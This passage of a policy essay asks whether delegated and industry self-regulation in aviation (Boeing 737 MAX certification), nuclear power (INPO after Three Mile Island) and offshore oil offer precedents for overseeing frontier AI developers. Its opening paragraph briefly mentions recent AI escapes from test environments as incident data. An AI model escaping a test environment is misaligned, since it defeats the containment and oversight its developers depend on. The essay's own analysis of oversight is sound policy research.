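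The lack of an accident record makes it hard to know whether any arrangement is working. If a catastrophe has the same chance *p* of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% for any *p* below about 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore not rule out an annual risk of one in four at the usual 95% standard. A fleet of 100 reactors would accumulate 1,000 reactor-years over the same decade, and if none had an accident, the limit would fall to about 0.3% per reactor per year. AI developers do accumulate smaller incidents quickly, including the recent escapes from test environments. Those would help most if small failures had the same causes as large ones, as they often do in aviation, but no one yet knows whether this is true for AI.

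These differences weaken the optimists' best evidence. AI developers could copy the meetings, shared data and inspections of the consortia that Simpson and colleagues studied, but they would still have to invent much of what the inspectors check. The film ratings that Sacks admires are a worse precedent, because a rating warns people who are choosing whether to watch a film, while an AI accident could hurt people who never chose to use the system.

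They also weaken the case for copying public regulators. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a plant's records. AI inspectors with full legal authority would still need to know what to measure, and a test required by law can still be a poor one. The financial crises don't prove that AI developers will fail to police themselves, either. Banks can fail because depositors and lenders lose confidence in them, but an AI model can cause harm without anything quite like that happening.

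No industry offers a controlled experiment. American nuclear plants had a federal regulator and an industry body at the same time, so it is hard to say how much credit each deserves. People also notice delegation mainly when it ends in disaster, so the familiar cases are a biased sample.

The precedents are still useful, because some of them depend more on incentives than on technology. An auditor's fear of losing a client, for example, is the same whether the client makes pipelines or language models. Past failures are also a better guide to AI than past successes. A scheme that succeeded may have needed good tests, a stable product and a watchful regulator, and AI may lack any one of these. But if checkers failed in an industry with good tests and decades of experience, checkers with worse tests are unlikely to do better. The comparison is most reliable when a failure was caused by a conflict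 of interest that AI developers share, rather than by something particular to the older industry, such as a run on a bank.

### The disputed questions

The disagreements come down to eight questions:

- Can a regulator check work that it has delegated to a company's own staff, or does it lose the knowledge it would need to catch their mistakes?
- Do competitors police one another when an accident at one company hurts them all?
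- Does a voluntary code change what companies do if breaking it brings no penalty?
- Do firms measure their own risk truthfully when a lower figure saves them money?
- Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?
- Can companies act jointly against a harm when people disagree about what counts as harmful?
- Does supervision by a government agency make an industry body work, or can both fail together?
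- Does frontier AI meet the conditions on which the good outcomes depended?

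## Can a regulator check work it has delegated? Boeing and the 737 MAX

The best-documented case of a regulator delegating its checks to the company it regulates comes from aircraft certification. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators from Congress, the Department of Transportation and several countries' aviation authorities then examined how the FAA had approved the design. The investigations found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known of dangers that the agency's own engineers did not understand.

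### How the FAA delegates certification

Before an airline can fly a US-built airliner, the manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design and an airworthiness certificate for the individual aircraft. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets federal safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Delegation affects only that finding. Congress lets the FAA authorize qualified people outside the agency to make it on its behalf, and the FAA has relied on such people for more than 50 years.

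Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of whom worked for manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. It then created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes a whole organization to set up a unit of its own employees, who inspect, test and make findings of compliance for the FAA. Boeing appoints, pays and supervises the members of its unit, who numbered about 1,500 according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

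The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood designs to company units and keep its own specialists for anything novel or critical to safety. Members of Boeing's unit also had to go through company managers and advisers to reach the agency's experts, an arrangement meant to spare the FAA a stream of questions. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later concluded that Boeing's procedures had kept members from raising concerns freely with the FAA. Former members made a similar complaint in The Daily Herald's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019), saying that the loss of direct contact had taken away their protection and given managers more chances to push for shortcuts.

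### MCAS, from design to the crashes

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft had two sensors on its fuselage that measured the angle at which it met the oncoming air, but MCAS used the reading from only one. If that reading was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

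In November 2012, when MCAS was still supposed to operate only in extreme flight conditions, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four members of its ODA unit knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

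Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep attention away from MCAS. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required any. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, because a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A member of the ODA unit agreed to the plan.

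In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, within the range of normal flight, and gave it more authority over the stabilizer, to meet an FAA requirement on how the aircraft behaves near a stall. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the change, told committee staff in 2020 that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had not known about the simulator test either. According to Time, engineers told The Seattle Times that Boeing's safety analysis understated the system's power and missed its ability to reset each time a pilot responded.

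Within hours of Teal's approval, Boeing asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that FAA pilots who flew the MAX in tests that summer did know, and that Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff while playing down its importance. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA did not focus on it.

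The FAA was meanwhile delegating more of the work to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later handed it to Boeing. The Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing’s 737 Max crisis*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, adds that turnover had left two relatively inexperienced FAA engineers overseeing Boeing's early work on the system. Once Boeing had responsibility for approving MCAS, it no longer had to share the details with the FAA.

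In December 2015 a member of Boeing's unit asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a member again raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues discounted it. That concern never reached the FAA, which certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise the nose. The same thing had happened on the aircraft the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four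 times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

The FAA had more than four months between the crashes. It began to question Boeing about MCAS in detail in January 2019. Its staff concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood how MCAS worked from what Boeing had submitted. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed. The agency grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

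### What the investigators found

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of them senior, according to the international Joint Authorities Technical Review. That is roughly one FAA engineer for every 60 members of Boeing's unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 employees in a 2020 report and 47 in a 2021 report. The review also found only two technical staff assigned to each Boeing aircraft program, some of them new engineers. The reviewers suspected that the office's engineers had been too little involved in the work to have the technical insight to judge the MAX. If so, delegation had caused the FAA to lose knowledge it needed to supervise the delegated work.

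In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed the members of its own unit. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 54% of respondents in the service that certifies aircraft said the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% said outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Both surveys measure perceptions, and FAA engineers may dislike delegation partly because it takes over their work. Boeing's employees had no such reason to complain, so the 39% figure is more persuasive.

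The House committee documented four cases in the MAX program in which members of Boeing's unit failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one, Boeing discovered in August 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. A member of the unit agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The committee conceded that not every case broke an FAA rule. The rules required members to check for compliance, which they could do without telling the FAA everything they knew about safety.

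In a 2021 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in milder language. It said Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft models. The FAA also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence. World of Aviation reported that in some instances the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations.

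People inside the government had foreseen much of this. Fortune (2019) reported that FAA employees had warned seven years earlier that Boeing had too much influence over approvals. Auditors confirmed in 2012 that the agency had not done enough to "hold Boeing accountable". In February 2017, a month before the MAX was approved, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to move engineers from early review to audits after certification. They wrote that such audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that many aircraft might already be carrying passengers by then. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, but the MCAS case closely matches their prediction.

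### What the 96% figure measures

The better-documented figures for how much of its own work Boeing certified are lower than the 96% people often cite, and they measure several different things. The 96% claim probably goes back to The New York Times' *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (2019).

| Figure | What it counts | Whose aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 28 of 87 (32%) | Certification tasks that the FAA delegated in 2013 | The 737 MAX |
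| 79 of 91 (87%) | Certification tasks that the FAA had delegated by November 2016 | The 737 MAX |
| About 94% | Certification activities that manufacturers approved for their own aircraft in 2018 | Four US manufacturers together |
| Over 90% | Certification tasks that people outside the FAA performed, from a 2013 government report | The whole industry |

People could easily confuse the 94% with 96%, but the 94% isn't a figure for Boeing, and it describes the year after the MAX was certified. For the MAX itself, 87% is the figure to use.

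These figures all count every task equally, so a finding about cabin fittings carries as much weight as one about flight controls. If MCAS had fallen under a single task and the FAA had kept that task, the delegated share would have dropped only from 87% to 86%, but FAA engineers would have studied the system that caused the crashes. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* notes that a share above 90% is not in itself a problem, then discusses the FAA's shortage of qualified staff. The percentages also don't show how carefully the FAA reviewed the work of Boeing's unit.

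### The defense of delegation

The main evidence for delegation is that flying became extremely safe while the FAA relied on it. Deaths per passenger on US commercial flights fell by 95% over the two decades to 2018. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in an accident in that period. According to Roberts's *The FAA delegating safety assessments to Boeing is not new*, critics had already attacked the FAA in the mid-1990s for letting Boeing control much of the certification of the 777, and that aircraft went on to have a good safety record.

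This evidence supports delegation in general better than it supports ODA. Most airliners flying in the 2010s had designs that the FAA approved when it still chose its representatives and spoke to them directly, before ODA took full effect in 2009. The House committee points out that two Boeing aircraft developed under ODA, the 787 and the MAX, were both grounded over safety problems. Pilots, air traffic controllers and voluntary safety-reporting groups also contributed to the safety record. Figures for US airlines leave out both MAX crashes because neither airline was American.

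Cost is a second argument for delegation, as the FAA's estimate of 10,000 extra employees suggests. The Cato Institute argues that hiring enough government engineers to second-guess every design decision would be prohibitively expensive. It adds that such an agency would ask for more safety than the public would pay for, because it would face scrutiny only after accidents. But Cato also criticizes delegation, which it describes as closer to an unregulated market than the public realizes, without the scrutiny that companies would face if everyone knew they were checking themselves.

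In January 2020 a Special Committee that the Secretary of Transportation had appointed after the crashes supported keeping delegation, with improvements. Its summary, published by the Department of Transportation (2020), describes safety as a web of events and actions that are often manageable separately but can combine with unintended results. This description fits the MAX fairly well, since a faulty sensor, an incomplete maintenance log and powerful software combined on the Lion Air flight. It is a weaker answer to the charge that members of Boeing's unit knew about the danger and did not report it.

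The best argument in defense of delegation is that the FAA's own judgment was often poor. FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. They also let Boeing leave a modern crew-alerting system off the MAX, accepting that adding one would be impractical and expensive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the FAA had reviewed Boeing's safety assessment of the 787's battery and missed the assessment's main flaw. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, and that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general.

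It is hard to say whether the crashes would have happened without delegation. FAA engineers working from Boeing's description of MCAS as a minor addition might have approved it too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. That seems right, but Boeing had reasons to keep the specialists from being fully informed under any system. Delegation made this easier. The FAA had some 1,500 representatives inside the company, but the ones who knew most about MCAS had no duty to tell the agency and no easy way to do so.

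### The 2020 act and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency power to approve members of ODA units, which restores some of the control it gave up in 2005. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings on critical design features. This provision responds to the four-second assumption behind MCAS.

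The act also raised the previously small penalties for pressuring members of an ODA unit. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. Boeing would have owed Southwest about the same amount per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training. An earlier settlement of 13 enforcement cases cost Boeing $12 million at first, with up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. Boeing's gross profits over roughly the same years exceeded $80 billion.

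On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. No one was seriously hurt. *FAA not good at overseeing Boeing* (Shepardson, 2024) reported that the plug was missing key bolts. Mechanics at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed it for repairs and failed to secure it properly afterwards. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the NTSB found gaps in Boeing's quality checks and called the FAA's oversight of such removals ineffective.

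The door plug is a poor example of failed self-certification, although people often cite it as a second case. The fault was in the assembly of one aircraft, whereas MCAS was a design fault in every MAX. The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so a government inspector, not a Boeing employee, would have signed off this aircraft. A final inspection can easily miss a problem with bolts behind a cabin wall, so someone had to be watching the factory to catch the mistake.

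The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), published in October, found those processes ineffective. Agency policy called for 18 audits a year to cover all of Boeing and its suppliers, which the auditors thought inadequate for so large a manufacturer, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). The FAA had no effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories. It also had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system, the company's formal process for finding and reducing hazards, worked. The inspector general made 16 recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*.

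An expert panel required by the 2020 act published its report in February 2024, a few weeks after the door plug accident. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing had reorganized its ODA unit, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Pressure on the factory floor also persisted. In a survey of Boeing employees in May 2024, only 47% of answers about schedule pressure were favorable, according to a memo by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

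### What the FAA has given back

The FAA never closed Boeing's ODA unit, and in May 2025 it renewed the authorization for three years. It did withdraw Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, the last check on each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production faults. Boeing resumed issuing certificates for some of these aircraft on 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025).

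Ten months later the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft, effective 20 July 2026. The FAA (2026) explained that over eight months it had seen comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the agency also raised the monthly limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft to 47 over the past year.

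The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and rare in this field, because they compared the company's checks with the government's on similar aircraft from the same factories. They could have shown whether Boeing was more lenient, but not what both sets of inspectors missed, and the door plug had already got past government inspectors. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing results, which gave it a strong reason to be careful. Its unit may behave differently once the comparison stops and the company is trying to build more aircraft.

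In design approval, by contrast, the FAA has become more directly involved. It certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, on 3 August 2026 after nearly a decade of review. In its certification statement, the FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and other novel or critical areas. It also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. The FAA had relied too heavily on Boeing in these areas when it certified the first MAX.

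It is too early to know whether returning the certificates was wise. In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit of the FAA's oversight, this time covering manufacturers and their suppliers. The office had last audited supplier oversight in 2008. Focal News reports that Boeing was then struggling to raise MAX production from 42 to 47 aircraft a month, and that the company said it would not rush.

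### When delegation works

Delegation is safest for routine work that the regulator can repeat. The final check on a finished aircraft is fairly close to this, since inspectors know what to look for and hundreds of similar aircraft are built each year. If a company's inspectors grow lenient, the FAA can find out by inspecting a sample. But MCAS was new software whose danger depended on how pilots would react when startled, and no one at the FAA could repeat Boeing's analysis. This makes delegation harder to copy for products that are mostly new, such as frontier AI models.

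A regulator that wants to review the novel parts of a design itself has to identify them, and the FAA left that largely to Boeing. The applicant often knows best what is new about its product, but it also pays for the extra scrutiny. The regulator therefore needs enough specialists to assess the design independently and reassess it when it changes. On the MAX, the FAA delegated more as the aircraft neared approval, even though MCAS had become more dangerous.

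The company's own checkers are useful to the regulator only if they can talk to it. An engineer in Boeing's unit who doubted MCAS could satisfy every formal duty by telling a colleague. A duty to report safety concerns directly to the regulator would have given that engineer a reason to contact it too. The 2020 act helps by requiring manufacturers to disclose more, but Boeing still pays the unit's members. As long as their managers set their salaries and decide on layoffs, some of them will probably keep quiet.

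Staffing is the hardest condition to meet. An agency that delegates because it lacks experts still needs the same kind of experts to supervise the delegates, and engineers who no longer do the work gradually lose the ability to judge it. The FAA could reasonably delegate most of the MAX's certification, but it needed to keep enough of the difficult work in-house for its engineers to stay good at it, and it needed managers who would back those engineers when they objected.

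## Do competitors police each other when one accident hurts them all? Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Since 1979, American nuclear utilities have inspected one another's plants through their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The inspectors include staff from other utilities, which would also suffer if the plant had a serious accident. Boeing's in-house checkers, by contrast, worked for the company that would lose money if they objected. INPO is probably the best evidence that companies can police one another, and the country has had no accident like Three Mile Island since. But INPO deserves only part of the credit, because federal regulation also became stricter after 1979 and almost half of the reactors later changed owners.

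### Why the utilities founded INPO

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier a valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but no one had warned the crew at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, describes each utility at the time as an "island unto itself".

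President Jimmy Carter asked a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) warned that a plant could meet the government's requirements and still be unsafe. It called for strict standards from the federal regulator and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. INPO therefore supplemented government regulation from the start.

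The utilities had their own reasons to act. The public judged nuclear power as a whole, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down other reactors by the same manufacturer that spring. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, gives more weight to the shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act. Shared liability probably explains less than Devanney thinks, because in 1979 the Act limited an operator's payment to $5 million per reactor for each accident, and a long shutdown could cost a utility far more.

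When one company's accident hurts them all, each has a reason to want the others to be careful, but each is still tempted to free-ride. Suppose 26 utilities run reactors, as in 2011, and an accident costs each of the others 4% of what it costs the plant's owner. The other 25 together then lose as much as the owner does. An owner that considers only its own losses will spend on safety as if accidents were half as harmful to the industry as they are. INPO gave the other utilities a way to press the owner for more safety.

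### How INPO judges a plant

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives the fullest public description of INPO's method. The Commission wanted the oil industry to copy it. At that time INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, using a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were utility employees who joined for that one visit and could not come from the utility under inspection.

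The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and one or two more writing up and reviewing its findings. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, engineering, training and how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want managers to aim only at completing them. The plant had to respond in writing with the actions it planned, and INPO gave poor performers more attention and help. INPO also sent useful lessons to the other utilities without naming the plant.

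INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Every year, usually in November, INPO's president took the utilities' chief executives into a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award.

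The grades also affected insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to a member's plant and the cost of lost power. The insurer could see the grades but not keep copies, and it charged less to cover plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, which none ever tried to do.

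INPO could afford good inspectors. It charged utilities fees based on how many reactors they owned, which brought in $99 million in 2010, and it matched industry salaries. It had no legal power to close a plant or fine its owner, but it reported serious problems at particular plants to the NRC, which could do both.

INPO's visit to each plant every two years now matters less than it did. Its chief executive, Robert Willard, said in March 2026 that INPO monitors plants continuously and discusses their performance with senior managers all year (transcript of the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). Just under 70% of sites are in the category that gets the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030, according to its executive Jeff Place (Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). This target is a little awkward for an inspector,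 because INPO could reach it by improving plants or by grading them more leniently.

### Rees's thesis and the Peach Bottom shutdown

Rees described INPO's approach as communitarian regulation. Utilities that could ruin one another began to behave like a community with its own "industrial morality". INPO spelled out what each job at a plant required, so a manager who ran a plant badly was letting colleagues down as well as breaking a rule. The chief executives' meeting worked because the executives understood the business and cared what their peers thought of them. Rees also argued that the NRC's power in the background gave INPO much of its influence.

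The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by Philadelphia Electric, shows how the two kinds of pressure combined. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began to report serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections, met with company officials and sent letters explaining its concerns in more detail.

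The plant kept running for more than two years before the NRC ordered it to shut down in March 1987. The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. Philadelphia Electric then sent the NRC a restart plan, which a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. INPO criticized the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. After that, other utilities had little doubt about INPO's influence.

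The case supports Rees, though perhaps not in the way supporters of self-regulation would like, because private pressure alone did not fix Peach Bottom. INPO found the problem early and pursued it, which is more than Boeing's checkers did with MCAS. But the executives were forced out only after the NRC's order had cut off the plant's income and given the company a reason to need its peers' approval.

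### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

American reactors have become much safer by the available measures. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, by 2011 the industry had significantly reduced its emergency shutdowns (scrams) and cut its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of the 1980s level. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, gives more recent figures in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Reactors have had about half as many scrams a year since 2020 as from 2000 to 2004, despite a slight rise in the last years of data. Accident precursors, the events and equipment faults that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024.

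Plants also produce more power. A reactor's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. The US average rose from under 60% in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s.

INPO's share of this improvement is hard to measure because every US nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. But that result depends on what the model assumes would have happened without INPO. King's figures begin when INPO was already 20 years old, and King attributes the improvement since then to many factors, including better maintenance, extra safety equipment and changes that stop one faulty component from disabling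 a plant. INPO may well have encouraged these, though utilities had other reasons to adopt them.

The NRC changed at the same time as the industry. The NRC's ten-year review in 1989 reported that the Kemeny Commission's recommendations and other studies had led to substantial changes in both. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the agency's interventions with restoring a healthy attitude to safety at several troubled plants. But *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), accuses the NRC of letting significant safety problems fester for nearly twenty years. If that is right, INPO may deserve more of the credit for the early improvement. However, neither group is friendly to the NRC, so the Union's praise for its interventions is more persuasive than POGO's criticism.

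Electricity markets also changed. Beginning in the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. A 10% gain at half of the reactors would raise the whole fleet's output by about 5%, or four to five points of capacity factor. The fleet's average rose by more than 30 points, and it had already reached the high seventies before the first sales. Market reform can't explain most of that improvement, so INPO, the NRC and the operators' growing experience may account for some of the rest.

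Some officials had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing safety changes at the plants that utilities sold with those at the plants they kept. Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold plants relative to the others, though the individual estimates were noisy because such events are rare. Hausman's explanation is that an owner selling power at market prices loses a lot of money when a safety problem closes the plant, whereas a utility with regulated prices could often pass its costs on to customers.

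In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected problems in the data and methods of this line of research and found much smaller and less significant effects. It is therefore safer to conclude that the sales did not noticeably harm safety than that they improved it.

These studies don't measure INPO's effect, because INPO inspected both groups of plants and comparing them can't reveal a benefit they shared. They do show that INPO's peer pressure had left room for better performance by 2000, because a stronger profit motive brought further gains. This complicates Simpson and colleagues' conclusion that industry consortia were key to better safety in nuclear power. INPO very probably helped, and the Peach Bottom case shows how, but no one has a good estimate of how much.

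### What INPO and its international counterpart missed

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that in 1977 had come close to the kind of accident that later happened at Three Mile Island, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant in that time without finding it. Peer evaluation was a weak protection because the peers shared a mistaken belief, common in the industry, that boric acid would dry on a hot surface and do little damage.

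The NRC also failed as a backstop. Its staff had wanted the plant to close for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. Capacity factors would not have revealed the damage, because the plant kept producing power while the acid was causing it. Two years after the discovery, INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004).

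INPO's secrecy makes such failures harder for outsiders to catch. Apart from the private meeting and the insurer's visits, it gives a plant's assessment only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers. This is reasonable, since managers may admit more to a visiting team if reporters and lawyers won't read the results. But people who live near a plant can't learn its grade, and independent researchers can't easily check whether good grades predict safe operation. The Deepwater Horizon commission noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists had faulted INPO for lax inspections at some plants and asked whether the industry's payments compromised it. Willard told the NRC conference that INPO "weren't very transparent" even with the regulator 13 years earlier, though they now share much more.

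The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, took peer review to other countries. It did not prevent the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Japanese plant's emergency generators and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviews mainly covered how people ran a plant and largely excluded its design, including whether its defenses could withstand a tsunami of that size. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover emergency preparedness and some aspects of design.

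WANO also lacked much of what helped INPO. Its members were in dozens of countries, whose regulators varied widely in strength. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a WANO team that found a serious problem there had no equivalent of the NRC to back it up. Politics can also divide an international body. Place told Gallier that several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow center to its Paris center because of the war in Ukraine.

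### The oil industry's copy

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. Nine months later, the presidential commission on the disaster recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute, modeled mainly on INPO, to supplement stronger government oversight. The commission also looked at the chemical industry's weaker voluntary program. The oil industry had plenty of money, and its companies had just learned that one company's accident could hurt them all, because the government had responded to BP's blowout by suspending deepwater drilling for everyone.

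The commission saw several obstacles. US nuclear plants stayed in one place and used a small number of known designs. Oil companies drilled in changing locations with new technology they wanted to keep secret, so they had more to lose from letting a competitor's engineer inspect a rig. The companies ranged from large multinationals to small independents, and close cooperation might expose them to antitrust lawsuits. Responsibility on a single rig was also divided. BP was in charge of the well that exploded, but Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement.

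The commission insisted most firmly that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group, must not run the new body. API wrote many of the industry's technical standards, which the Department of the Interior adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. API had also spent years resisting a federal requirement that each company have a full safety management system. INPO, by contrast, leaves lobbying to a separate organization, the Nuclear Energy Institute.

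Not everyone accepted that the whole industry had a problem. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel* reports that Randall Luthi, who had run the federal offshore regulator until January 2009, pointed out that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf without a similar accident. That record was weaker evidence of safety than he suggested, because the commission had found that companies there lost control of a well 79 times between 1996 and 2009. It had also found that offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, where many of the same companies operated.

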